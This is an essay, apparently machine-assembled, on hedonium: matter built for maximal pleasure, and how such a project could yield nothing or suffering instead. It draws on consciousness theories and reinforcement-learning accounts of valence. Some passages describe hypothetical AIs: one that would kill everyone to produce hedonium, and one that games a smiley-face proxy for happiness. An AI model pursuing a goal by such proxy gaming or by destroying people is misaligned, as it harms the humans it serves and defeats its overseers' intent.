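# Sign errors and near misses in matter engineered for bliss

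## What would engineered bliss be, and what is a near miss?

Hedonium is hypothetical matter or computing hardware arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for the energy it uses. The idea grew out of utilitarian ethics, which ranks outcomes by the happiness and suffering in them. It now appears mostly in arguments about the far future and about what a powerful AI might do if told to maximise happiness. A few writers think a universe full of hedonium would be the best possible outcome, though most people who encounter the idea are repelled by it.

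Suppose a builder goes ahead anyway. The builder takes the best available theory of pleasure, finds the structure that needs the fewest resources to count as blissful under that theory, and fills a region of space with copies. If the theory is wrong, the copies might feel nothing, or they might be in pain. Because they all follow one design, they would all have the same flaw.

### Hedonium, dolorium, utilitronium

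Carl Shulman introduced the word hedonium in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He started from computronium, matter arranged to compute as much as possible, and supposed that engineers could trim a conscious program until it had only the features that produce pleasure or pain. He used "hedonium" for computronium tuned to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for computronium tuned to produce the most pain. His default guess was that a joule would produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium.

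In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is pleasure and which leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not need. It might keep the reward circuitry and drop memory, perception, planning and language. It might also simulate minds coarsely, without individual neurons, replace repeated computations with lookups in a stored table, or have many minds share most of one machine. The AI would check each shortcut against "its definition of pleasure". If that definition is wrong, any of these shortcuts could eliminate the pleasure, and a mind without language or memory would struggle to report the problem.

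Utilitronium is the older and broader term. LessWrong (2010), a community blog with its own wiki, had a page on it two years before Shulman's post. The Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* entry defines it as fairly uniform matter optimised for maximum utility, where utility means whatever the optimiser values. For an AI whose only goal is paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. According to the entry, no uniform arrangement of matter would be best for someone who values friendship, knowledge and art together, so there may be no utilitronium for that person to build. Hedonium is the version for a hedonistic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain. Some people use the two words as synonyms, according to the *Hedonium* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's forum and wiki. LessWrong also lists the term "orgasmium".

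Hedonium is blissful by definition, so hedonium cannot suffer. A builder makes a candidate, which counts as hedonium only if the theory behind it is right.

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it, and its zero point is the level at which an experience is neither good nor bad. *Hedonium is AI Alignment*, an essay that argues for converting the universe into hedonium, explains valence through choice. It numbers the moments of a person's life, giving higher numbers to those the person would prefer to live again. This ranks the moments but does not show how much better one is than another, or where good stops and bad begins. The essay needs both because it goes on to add valence up.

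A stripped-down design couldn't tell anyone whether it feels bliss, so a builder has to maximise some measurable proxy for valence, and philosophers disagree about what that proxy should track. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out two rival families of theories. On attitudinal theories, a sensation is pleasant because its subject takes pleasure in having it, which seems to require a mind that can hold attitudes towards its own sensations. On phenomenal theories, pleasantness is part of how the experience itself feels, perhaps one distinctive feeling, so a much simpler system might be enough. The most efficient design under one family could easily produce no pleasure under the other.

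### Why the copies would swamp everything else

Shulman proposed that a hedonistic utilitarian could approximate the value of colonising the galaxy with two terms:

$$V \approx H \cdot E_{h} - D \cdot E_{d}$$

Here $H$ is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, $D$ is the pain that dolorium yields per joule, and $E_h$ and $E_d$ are the energy that civilisations are expected to spend on each. Shulman leaves people out of the formula because life generates pleasure and pain at a very low density compared with what technology might allow, and because the Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than all life on Earth uses.

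Some round figures (not his) show the size of the gap. The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use about 1.6 × 10¹¹. A builder who captured one billionth of the Sun's output would have 4 × 10¹⁷ watts, 2.5 million times the power of all human brains. Even if the design gave no more pleasure per joule than an ordinary brain on an ordinary day, it would produce as much pleasure as 2.5 million humanities, and it is meant to give far more.

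Bostrom used the same arithmetic to propose a compromise. As the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) points out, existing human brains are not the most efficient way of making pleasure, so an AI trying to produce hedonium would probably kill everyone. Haggstrom quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for human use and converting the rest. That would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Sparing humanity would therefore reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion, which also shows how little ordinary lives weigh in such a calculation.

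Many people reject the sum altogether. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) observed that the prospect of utilitronium "leaves almost everyone cold", partly because of the loss of self: if someone's matter became undifferentiated bliss, the bliss would not seem to be theirs. *Hedonium is AI Alignment* attributes this kind of distaste to confusion. It compares an ordinary middle-class life with an equally long one spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss, and claims that people would see the second life as better if they stopped mistaking variety for quality. That argument will persuade readers who already think that only the feel of experience matters, but it gives little reason to agree to those who also want other people in their lives.

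The usual argument also depends on each copy counting. Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. If they share one, further identical copies add no bliss or pain, and a builder would have to vary the copies to gain anything from making more.

If each copy counts, the same calculation applies to suffering. A billionth of the Sun's output, used to run a design that turned out to produce suffering, would outweigh every good thing in human life by the same enormous factor.

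### Bliss, nothing or suffering

A region built for bliss can turn out in three ways. It may be hedonium or something near it, if the theory behind it is right. It may have no experience at all, which is the null outcome. Or it may suffer. In Shulman's formula, a region using energy $E$ is worth up to $H \cdot E$ if it is blissful, zero if it is null, and as little as $-D \cdot E$ if it suffers. Dolorium is that worst case. A design that fails by accident is not optimised for pain as dolorium is, so it need not be nearly as bad, though the definitions don't rule that out.

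The builder needs a theory of which systems are conscious and a theory of which conscious states feel good, and mistakes in the two are quite different. The null outcome comes from a mistake about consciousness. In an old and extreme example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, retold in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), an AI told to maximise human happiness uses smiles as its measure of success and fills the universe with smiley faces. This maximises the measure, but none of the faces is conscious. A realistic null outcome would be harder to recognise, since the structure might reproduce much of what happens in a happy brain.

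Suffering comes from a mistake about valence. The structure does have experiences, but they fall on the wrong side of the zero point. (They could also land on it. A thing that was conscious and felt neither good nor bad would be worth as little to a hedonist as an unconscious one.)

If the builder is wrong about consciousness and the structure feels nothing, the project wastes its energy and destroys whatever the builder cleared to make room. That loss could be everything, if people gave up their own lives for the project, but the value of the region itself cannot fall below zero. If the builder is wrong about valence, the structure may suffer, and the region's value can fall as far as that of dolorium, matter that suffers as much as possible. Because a structure that feels nothing cannot feel pain, someone who doubts that the builder's hardware could be conscious has reason both to expect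 less good from the project and to fear it less.

Builders could also make the opposite mistake about consciousness. The machinery that powers, copies and repairs the blissful units might have experiences that nobody planned for, and these could be unpleasant even if the builders were right about every unit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) raises a similar worry about large AI systems in general, which might contain suffering "subroutines" that serve some other goal.

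### Near misses and s-risks

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in the far future on his website Reducing Suffering, calls an outcome a near miss when an attempt falls just short of its goal and hurts a great many people or other creatures because it came close rather than missing widely. He takes the phrase from a dictionary sense, "something that falls just short of success", and warns that this is "sort of the opposite" of its meaning in accident prevention. There, a near miss is an event such as two aircraft almost colliding, where nobody is hurt but a slight change in timing would have killed people.

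In Tomasik's general definition, a near miss happens when someone tries to convey a goal, the goal comes through slightly altered, and the outcome is worse than if they had never tried. For matter engineered for bliss, the comparison is with leaving the region alone. A null outcome is then mostly waste. A region that suffers is a near miss in the full sense, since it exists only because someone wanted to make something happy, and an indifferent builder would have left empty space or made paperclips. Tomasik was writing about AI goals, and his two examples are an AI whose goal has its sign flipped and an AI that fills space with slightly malformed minds. The flipped goal is a sign error, a mistake that makes a system produce or pursue the opposite of what its makers intended. The malformed minds show that a near miss can happen without a sign error.

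Writers call the risk of suffering on a large enough scale an s-risk, short for suffering risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that made s-risks its main focus, credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term. It defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. By this definition, a failed galaxy of hedonium would be an s-risk, but a failed test patch in a laboratory would not, though it would still be terrible.

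In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An event can pose one of the two kinds of risk without the other. The Center's example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, and the future would keep nearly all of its potential, but the unhappy beings would vastly outnumber all the humans who have ever lived.

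### How much the suffering counts

Whether that future is a triumph with a flaw in it depends on one's moral view. Classical utilitarians would say it is a triumph, because they judge outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, weighted equally. Suffering-focused views give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness, and that priority ranges from mild to absolute. A strict negative utilitarian counts only suffering, and so sees no gain in hedonium even when it works.

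The Center on Long-Term Risk expresses the difference as a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness that a person thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. If there are three equal regions, one blissful, one empty and one in pain exactly as intense as the bliss, they sum to zero at a rate of one to one. At ten to one, the blissful region makes up for only a tenth of the painful one, and the builder would need nine more like it to offset the rest. Shulman distinguished traditional from "negative-biased" utilitarians in much the same way, by the trades between hedonium and dolorium that each would accept.

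### Which structures would feel anything

The chance of a null outcome depends on what consciousness is, and there are several families of theories about that. Functionalists hold that a state is conscious because of the role it plays, meaning what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. If they are right, a system with the right organisation would be conscious on any hardware that could run it. Shulman's picture of hedonium as trimmed software on very efficient computers depends on this view or a similar one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom explicitly make the corresponding assumption that a suitably built AI could be conscious.

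Other theorists tie consciousness to a system's physical make-up. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness belongs to the physical system's cause-and-effect structure, so two machines could run the same program and differ completely in what they feel. Pearce (2017) holds a physicalist view on which digital computers can have at most trivial experience. Biological theorists look to living tissue, for instance to how brains regulate bodies to keep them alive. If any of these views is right, a program for bliss on an ordinary chip would be a null outcome however faithful the program, though matter of the right physical kind might still succeed.

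The blogger jacktlab's *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* describes illusionism as the view that experiences are real, and a burnt finger does hurt, but people are wrong to think that their experiences are private, indescribable or immaterial. On this view, pain is a certain physical process, not something extra that the process produces. Someone who reproduced the whole process that people call pleasure would therefore have made pleasure, and jacktlab uses this to argue that someone should try.

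Agreement among philosophers gives the builder limited guidance, because the theories overlap. According to a figure jacktlab cites, 55 percent of philosophers of mind are physicalists, meaning that they take mental states to be physical states. But a functionalist, a biological theorist and an illusionist can all be physicalists and still disagree about whether a particular chip feels anything. Illusionism also replaces the metaphysical question with a moral one, about which parts of the physical process make pleasure worth having. People laugh when they are pleased and many animals do not, and jacktlab asks whether that could make the animals' pleasure count for less.

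## How could matter built for bliss feel nothing?

A builder could follow a recipe for pleasure exactly and still make something that feels nothing, because theories of consciousness disagree about which objects have experiences. The theories don't differ only in how many objects they count as conscious. One device can have rich experiences according to the first theory and none according to the second, while the reverse is true of another device.

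Matter built for bliss could take at least three forms. The first is an ordinary computer chip running a program for bliss, perhaps a faithful simulation of a delighted brain. The second is a flat lattice of simple logic gates, each linked only to its neighbours. The third is living neural tissue, like the brain organoids that biologists grow in dishes.

| Candidate | Functionalism | Integrated information theory | Biological views |
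|---|---|---|---|
| Program for bliss on an ordinary chip | Conscious, if the program has the right organisation | Next to nothing, whatever the program | Empty |
| Flat lattice of logic gates | Empty, since the gates do nothing that a mind does | Conscious, and more so as the lattice grows | Empty |
| Living neural tissue | Depends on what the tissue does | Depends on the wiring: rich if it is like cortex, poor if it is like cerebellum | The likeliest of the three, though tissue in a dish has no body to keep alive |

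The two verdicts on chips and lattices in the middle column come from integrated information theorists. The rest are inferences from what each camp generally holds. The biological column follows the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that computation is enough for consciousness and ties consciousness to being alive. Neural tissue has some chance of being conscious in every column, but it is the candidate furthest from the original idea of hedonium, which was to get away from slow, energy-hungry biological brains.

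### Why a computer running a happy brain might be almost empty

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from five features of experience that they take to be self-evident. An experience exists for itself, has parts, is specific, is unified, and has definite limits (a person has one experience at a time, with particular contents and at a particular speed). They then state what a physical system must be like to have each feature. The main requirement is that the system affects itself, so that its present state constrains its own past and future states.

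Proponents of integrated information theory measure consciousness with a number called Φ ("phi"), or integrated information. Roughly, an analyst considers the ways of cutting a system in two and finds the cut that destroys the least of its cause-and-effect structure. Φ is the amount that cut destroys. If some cut destroys nothing, the system is really two systems and its Φ is zero. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Two people in conversation form a system with some Φ, but each brain has far more, so there are two minds and no third one made of both.

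The theory therefore makes consciousness depend on wiring, and behaviour is a poor guide to it. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only from input to output, so Φ is zero. But an engineer can convert a network with loops into a larger feed-forward one that gives the same outputs, provided the computation runs for a limited number of steps. Tononi and Koch conclude that a feed-forward network copying a person's behaviour would be a perfect zombie. A builder who unrolled the loops in a blissful circuit to make it run faster would, on this theory, switch off the bliss without changing the circuit's outputs.

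Simulation fails for a related reason. Tononi and Koch argue that a computer simulating a brain would not be conscious as a result, just as a computer simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. The theory applies to the computer's physical transistors, not its software. Because each transistor connects to only a few others, Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny systems of very low Φ, each lasting about one clock tick, whether it runs a brain simulation or a spreadsheet.

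"Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?" argues that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing", even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. On that account, even a light sensor wired to one bit of memory has a sliver of experience, so a warehouse of chips running a bliss program would contain countless tiny experiences unrelated to the program. Nobody has a theory of whether those experiences are pleasant.

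*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) argues formally that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, perhaps by simulating each neuron, without having the person's experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts an objection from the philosopher David Chalmers. Integrated information theory tells an analyst to search every level of description and keep the one with the highest Φ, and Chalmers asks why a running program, which is one of those levels, doesn't count. The reply is that two systems can be equivalent in function but differ in causal structure, and only the causal structure matters. The theory doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain whose physical parts had much the same causal structure as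 a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a human being.

Under the theory, a builder who had the right hardware could also go wrong by trying to save energy. Tononi and Koch hold that neurons contribute to experience even when silent, because they could have fired and their silence rules out some possible states of the system. If a drug disabled those same neurons, they would be just as quiet but would contribute nothing. Suppose an engineer removes the gates that never switch from a blissful unit. The unit would behave exactly as before, but its experience would change or disappear.

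Packing the units together is risky too. Tononi and Koch predict that if communication between the two halves of a brain fell gradually, one mind would at some point abruptly become two. This suggests that, conversely, blissful units with too many links to their neighbours would merge into one large subject with an experience nobody designed.

### Aaronson's lattice

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, asked what else has a high Φ. He used a simplified definition. Split a system of $n$ variables into parts $A$ and $B$. Set $A$ at random, hold $B$ fixed, and measure how much the next state of $B$ varies as a result. Call this $EI(A \to B)$, do the same in reverse, and add:

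$$\Phi(A,B) = EI(A \to B) + EI(B \to A)$$

The system's Φ is the value of this sum at its weakest split, the one where $\Phi(A,B)$ is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part. Without that adjustment for size, the weakest split would nearly always be one that separates a single variable from the rest.

Aaronson then described a system that does nothing but multiply a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, over and over. Each number takes one of $p$ values. He chose a matrix (a Vandermonde matrix) in which every block preserves as much information as a block of its size can, so each part depends on the other as heavily as possible wherever anyone makes the split. A small change to the matrix, which he needed to make the weakest split unique, gives

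$$\Phi = \frac{n}{2}\log_2 p$$

That is half of all the information the system can hold. With $n$ around 10¹⁴, which Aaronson thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible upper bound for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials, the same operation that lets a DVD player correct for scratches. Aaronson acknowledged that an abstract matrix is not a physical circuit, but he argued that a similar result could come from simple gates wired as an expander graph, a network in which every group of nodes has many links to the rest.

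Tononi accepted the conclusion. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi went further and said the complicated wiring is unnecessary, because a plain square grid of XOR gates is conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ.) Φ for such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates. For a single line of gates, Φ stays tiny however long the line is, so in his view the line is not conscious.

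Counting wires gives a rough idea of why. Cutting a line of gates in half severs one link, while cutting a square grid in half severs as many links as the grid has rows. With a trillion gates, the grid cut severs a million links. Cutting an expander in half severs even more, but there is soon no physical room for its long connections.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, points out that a large grid of XOR gates can have integrated information proportional to the square root of its size even if every gate stays at 0, at least in Aaronson's version of the measure. This is convenient for a builder who accepts the theory, because the grid is cheap, uniform, easy to extend and needs no software. Both Aaronson and a functionalist would conclude that the grid feels nothing, however large a region it filled.

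Tononi argued in defence that common sense has often been wrong, as it was about the Sun going round the Earth, and that a theory should be judged by facts. One of his examples was the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex. People who lose it remain conscious, which the theory would predict because the cerebellum's modules are poorly connected to one another.

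Aaronson replied that nobody knows the cerebellum is unconscious, since it might have a separate experience that its owner can never report. Tononi treats that possibility as too far-fetched to worry about, but he does not let his critics dismiss the idea of a conscious grid of gates in the same way. This looks like the most damaging point in the exchange, because the theory's best evidence rests on the same kind of intuition that Tononi asks people to give up about the grid. Aaronson also compared the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice, which people would reject rather than change their minds about ice.

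He allowed that a high Φ might be one of several things that consciousness requires. If so, chips might still not be conscious because they lack integration, and lattices would not be conscious because they lack the other requirements. Even if a builder were sure that a lattice was conscious, Φ would measure only how much experience it has, not whether that experience feels good. A regular lattice would look promising under the symmetry theory of valence, though, which links pleasantness to the symmetry of an experience's mathematical form.

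### What experiments can settle

Neuroscientists have begun to test the theories against each other, with supporters of each agreeing on the predictions beforehand. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published in *Nature* a test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures. Integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was in view, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity when the picture vanished, but this was mostly missing. Other predictions of both theories held up, so the results did not clearly favour either one.

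A clear winner would not have told a builder much about lattices, because such experiments rely on people saying what they saw. The best practical result that Tononi and Koch cite has the same limit. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure the complexity of the electrical echo. The echo becomes simpler in deep sleep, under several anaesthetics and in some brain-damaged patients, and by 2014 it had done so in every individual tested. But the researchers calibrated that index on people who were clearly awake or clearly not. Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, notes that there is no independent "consciousness-meter" against which to check a theory. A builder who had filled a region with lattices that felt nothing would still get exactly the readings the design called for.

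### A happy state with nothing to be happy about

Someone who thinks consciousness comes from running the right program still has to say which program produces happiness. Stuart Armstrong (2015) argued in *Hedonium's semantic problem* that stripping a mind down to its happiest moment may remove what made the moment happy.

His simplest example is a program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" to its maximum and internally repeats the statement that it has ultimate happiness. If English changed so that "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same program would describe the worst possible misery. Nothing inside the program determines which description is right, and the label means happiness only to the programmer.

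For Armstrong, a good enough fit with the world settles the question. He imagines Napoleon's thoughts during a battle occurring in Napoleon, in an artificial mind, and in a mind fighting a virtual battle. In each case, the thought "the enemy is advancing" corresponds to something, and the mind can make predictions and discover that they were wrong. He then imagines a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by chance from random particles, having the identical sequence of thoughts for a day. Armstrong calls this mind insane. Its thoughts are about Napoleon's battle only because an outsider recognises the pattern.

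Suppose a blissful unit's happiness consists partly in remembering an earlier joy. The unit must then have something that an outside analyst would identify as memory even if the programmer had named it "spatula". So it has to store things, retrieve them and use them, and it has to do so itself every time it runs. A note saying that memory is defined in another file isn't enough, since someone could edit that file.

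The unit might expect things to get better. Expectations sometimes turn out wrong, but if a builder runs the identical unit a trillion times, its expectation comes true every time or fails every time, and Armstrong doubts that it is still an expectation. He has the same worry about someone who values the freedom to explore but is copied into a universe with no space left to explore.

Armstrong concludes that the units would have to be much larger than people imagine, varied, and in real contact with their surroundings. They would then be very happy agents. He would probably not object to making those, though he doubts that "hedonium" is the right word for them.

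Some readers of the post thought Armstrong had changed the subject. One objected that the conditions for meaning anything and the conditions for feeling anything may be quite different, and that an animal with modest intelligence could be as happy as a person. Another asked about people with electrodes constantly stimulating their pleasure centres. Their lives would contain little else, yet their pleasure seems real, so the reader asked why a computer version would need a rich life around it. Armstrong answered that if surgeons could remove the rest of such a person's brain without changing anything, perhaps the person already lacked it.

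The reply is clever, but a rat's or a newborn's pleasure does not obviously depend on an accurate picture of the world. The argument works much better against labels and stored numbers than against a structure that reproduces what a brain does when something feels good. It also directly conflicts with integrated information theory. Tononi and Koch hold that the parts of an experience get their meaning from one another, so a face is as meaningful in a daydream as it is when the person is in the room. On that view, the Boltzmann brain's thoughts would be fully meaningful for as long as it lasted.

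### The proposal to build it anyway

The 2026 proposal by jacktlab starts from the fact that nobody has built hedonium or drawn up a blueprint for it. One reason to think the task is hopeless is that consciousness may be unknowable from outside. If it is, the best anyone can do is "cargo cult hedonium", which means assembling the brain features that usually accompany happiness and hoping that this produces a happy subject.

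Illusionism removes the obstacle. If pleasure is a certain functional state, a complete description of that state leaves no further fact hidden. The comparison is with life. Self-organisation, reproduction and the rest are what being alive consists of, rather than causes of it, so biologists no longer look for a vital essence that makes matter alive. Researchers would likewise stop asking whether a system is conscious and ask what it represents, what it seeks and avoids, how it monitors itself, and how all of these interact when it gets what it wants.

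The project would start by collecting the existing philosophical and scientific evidence on pleasure and pain. Researchers would then list signs that a system feels pleasure or pain, and design small working models to compare with present and future AI systems. Finally, if it were cheap, they would run the models of pleasure. jacktlab does not want to fill the universe with these models and claims only that, other things being equal, more happiness is good. jacktlab thinks illusionism is about 60 percent likely to be true and some form of the project is about 75 percent likely to be worthwhile.

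The gap between the two figures comes from an argument aimed at people who reject illusionism. jacktlab argues that nearly every theory ties experience closely to physical and functional properties, so a blueprint for the mechanism of pleasure would probably produce pleasure if it ran on the right hardware or living tissue. But the theories disagree about which hardware is right. Integrated information theorists would accept jacktlab's claim but deny that any ordinary chip qualifies.

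One commenter thought that if pleasure comes in degrees, the simplest thing that has any will have it only in the trivial sense that a thermostat pursues a goal. Trying to get the most pleasure from the fewest resources makes this worse, because it favours the cases where the word barely applies. Another commenter asked why a language model with a mapped internal signal for happiness, plus whatever extra parts a functional definition requires, isn't already hedonium. jacktlab answered that working out those parts is the project, and compared the question to asking why a plane isn't a rocket ship, given airtight doors, enough fuel and engines that work in a vacuum.

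When asked how anyone would know that it had worked, jacktlab answered that a finished neuroscience would give researchers a full causal account of why people report pleasure, and they could check whether the artificial version lacked any part of it. This check would fail if experience had no effects, because experience would then leave no trace in the causal account, but jacktlab considers that extremely unlikely. The test is reasonable for a copy of the human mechanism but much less informative for a drastically trimmed version, whose builder has left parts out on purpose and needs to know which of them mattered.

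One commenter objected to this on moral grounds, arguing that studying the systems will never reveal which features matter morally, because the concern comes from the researchers, who would have to study their own reactions as well. jacktlab had already conceded much of this by leaving it to philosophers to work out which features of pleasure make it good. So an illusionist builder could know every physical fact about a structure and still be unsure whether it is a success or a null outcome.

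The most radical criticism came from a commenter who argued that jacktlab describes illusionism too mildly. According to the commenter, illusionists deny that the felt quality of pleasure exists at all, so the project would be building the smallest machine that falsely believes it feels wonderful. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish support jacktlab's reading, since both insist that conscious experiences are real and that people misconceive them. If the commenter is right nonetheless, human pleasure has no felt quality either, and the distinction between hedonium and a null outcome needs redrawing for everybody.

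### What an empty region costs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a rich and technologically advanced society in which no one is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. A region of would-be hedonium that feels nothing lacks even the society. Nothing in it is harmed, because nothing in it is conscious. The loss is the energy used to build it, whatever the builder cleared to make room, and any good lives the region might have held later.

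How much of this a builder could recover depends on the hardware and on whether someone notices the error. Chips could be reprogrammed, but a lattice would have to be dismantled. The energy already used is lost either way. Since the structure feels nothing, nobody inside it would object, and the error could last as long as the power supply unless the builder left someone outside who still doubted the theory and had the authority to stop the project.

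## How could a theory of pleasure lead its builders to make pain?

Even if the builder gets consciousness right and every unit feels something, the builder still has to make that feeling a good one, and theories of valence disagree about how. Under one theory, the builder should hold a number at its maximum. Under others, the best structure is a run of pleasant surprises, a perfectly regular pattern of activity, or a small mind that wants whatever it is feeling. A structure that is blissful under one theory is often neutral under the rest. Most of these designs are also very similar to one that would cause pain, even if the theory behind the design is correct.

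### Reward and the missing zero

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent receives a number, its reward, after each action and gradually learns to collect as much reward as it can. The simplest theory of valence for such a system is that positive rewards feel good and negative rewards feel bad. On this theory, hedonium would be the smallest possible learner, with its reward stuck at the highest number the hardware can store.

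Agents usually discount the future. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. The value of a state $s$ is the discounted total that the agent expects to collect from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

An invented example shows the difficulty. An agent stands forever in front of three levers that pay 1, 2 and 3. It learns to pull the third lever every time, which is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, or 30 in all. Pulling the first lever every time would be worth 10. Now the designer subtracts 4 from every reward, so the levers pay −3, −2 and −1. The third lever is still the best of the three. Pulling it forever is worth −10, and pulling the first lever forever is worth −30. When a designer adds a constant $c$ to every reward, the value of every state moves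 by the same amount, and here $c$ is −4:

$$V'(s) = V(s) + \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = V(s) - \frac{4}{0.1} = V(s) - 40$$

Since every value falls by 40, the agent ranks its options in the same order and acts exactly as before. If the designer also lowers its starting expectations by 40, it will even make the same mistakes while learning. Under the reward theory, the first agent spends its existence in pleasure and the second in pain, but an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching the levers.

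A builder can't settle the matter by reading the machine's reward register, because the voltages there mean 3 or −1 only to the programmer, just as the label on Armstrong's "My_happiness" variable means happiness only to the programmer. Asking which moments the agent would rather repeat doesn't help either, because the two agents rank their moments identically.

Behaviour does reveal a difference between the two agents if they can end the task. Suppose the designer adds a fourth lever that stops it, after which the agent collects nothing, so pulling the lever has a value of 0. The first agent never pulls it because continuing has a value of 30, while the second pulls it immediately because continuing has a value of −10. A fixed time limit would not have this effect, since the agent would collect the same number of −4s whatever it did.

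An exit lever doesn't establish the zero point, the level at which an agent doesn't care whether it goes on, because the designer also chose the 0 for stopping. If the designer assigns −40 to stopping instead, the second agent stays at the levers and again behaves just like the first. Evolution probably did something similar to animals, since creatures that gave up whenever life felt bad would have left fewer descendants. So an animal's determination to stay alive is weak evidence that its life feels good. The problem is worse in hedonium, because an exit lever adds no pleasure and a builder trying to save energy would leave it out.

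Brains may not represent valence as a single number. The philosopher Peter Carruthers points out that people can trade good against bad but that the two don't lie on one scale around a midpoint (*On Valence*, 2023). Largely separate networks handle them. Positive valence mostly involves the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. Negative valence mostly involves the amygdala, the anterior insula and different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex.

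If that is right, brains have a natural zero, where both networks are inactive, and changing how we assign numbers to the signals could not turn one kind into the other. This is some reassurance for a builder who copies brains, but not for one who uses an ordinary reinforcement learner, which has one number and nothing that corresponds to the two networks.

### Better or worse than expected

Some theorists tie valence to the difference between what a system gets and what it expected, instead of to reward itself. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, the temporal difference error:

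$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s')$ is the value of the agent's current state, and $V(s)$ is the value of its previous state. The error is positive if things turned out better than expected and negative if they turned out worse. It also removes the problem of the shifted rewards. Once each agent has learned what to expect, the error is 3 + 27 − 30 = 0 for the agent whose best lever gives a reward of 3, and −1 − 9 + 10 = 0 for the agent whose best lever gives −1. Under this theory the two agents feel the same, as their behaviour suggests.

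In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, Berg (2026) makes the strong claim that valence is identical to prediction error relative to a goal. A learner needs to know the size of its error and which way to adjust, so its evaluation must have a sign. Felt valence also has a sign, comes in degrees, and points towards or away from goals. Berg argues that when two things share their structure and causal role, the best explanation is that they are the same thing, as heat turned out to be molecular motion.

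Berg cites convincing evidence that expectation shapes feeling. Dopamine neurons fire above their baseline when a reward is better than predicted and below it when the reward is worse. In one study, which the researchers replicated with more than 18,000 people, momentary happiness varied with recent expectations and prediction errors. In another, people received the same dose of a painkiller and the same painful heat. The drug worked twice as well when they expected relief and not at all when they expected the opposite.

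We would also see all of this if prediction errors caused feelings without being identical to them. A sceptic can point out that a spam filter computes millions of signed errors during training, yet few people believe it is suffering. Berg accepts the consequence that even simple learning systems have some minimal experience.

Under the theory, a stuck reward register would not produce bliss. In another invented case, a unit receives a reward of 10 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it comes to value its situation at 100, so its error is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0, and it feels neutral despite the constant maximum reward. Berg's version is stricter. A system that evaluates without learning, like a thermostat, has no experience at all, so a unit with nothing left to learn would be a null outcome.

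Suppose the power supply weakens and the reward slips from 10 to 9.9, making the error −0.1. Every copy would be slightly disappointed until its expectations caught up. If the reward kept slipping unpredictably, their expectations would never catch up. Every copy in a region that a reward theorist would score at 99 percent of perfect bliss would then be slightly unhappy.

To produce pleasure under this theory, the builder needs things to keep going better than expected. No supply of improvements lasts forever, so the obvious trick is to reset the unit's expectations after every step. Let $b$ be the value to which the builder resets them, and keep the reward at 10:

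$$\delta = 10 + 0.9b - b = 10 - 0.1b$$

If $b$ is 0, the unit has a delightful surprise of +10 at every step. If $b$ is 100, it feels neutral. If $b$ is 200, it has a disappointment of −10 at every step, even though its reward never leaves the maximum. One stored number decides between bliss and misery, and a builder could easily get it wrong. Someone might save a copy of the unit during an unusually good spell, for instance, and then run a trillion copies on ordinary rewards, so that each one is let down every time it restarts. (It's also unclear whether a unit that forgets each lesson immediately is learning in the sense Berg requires.)

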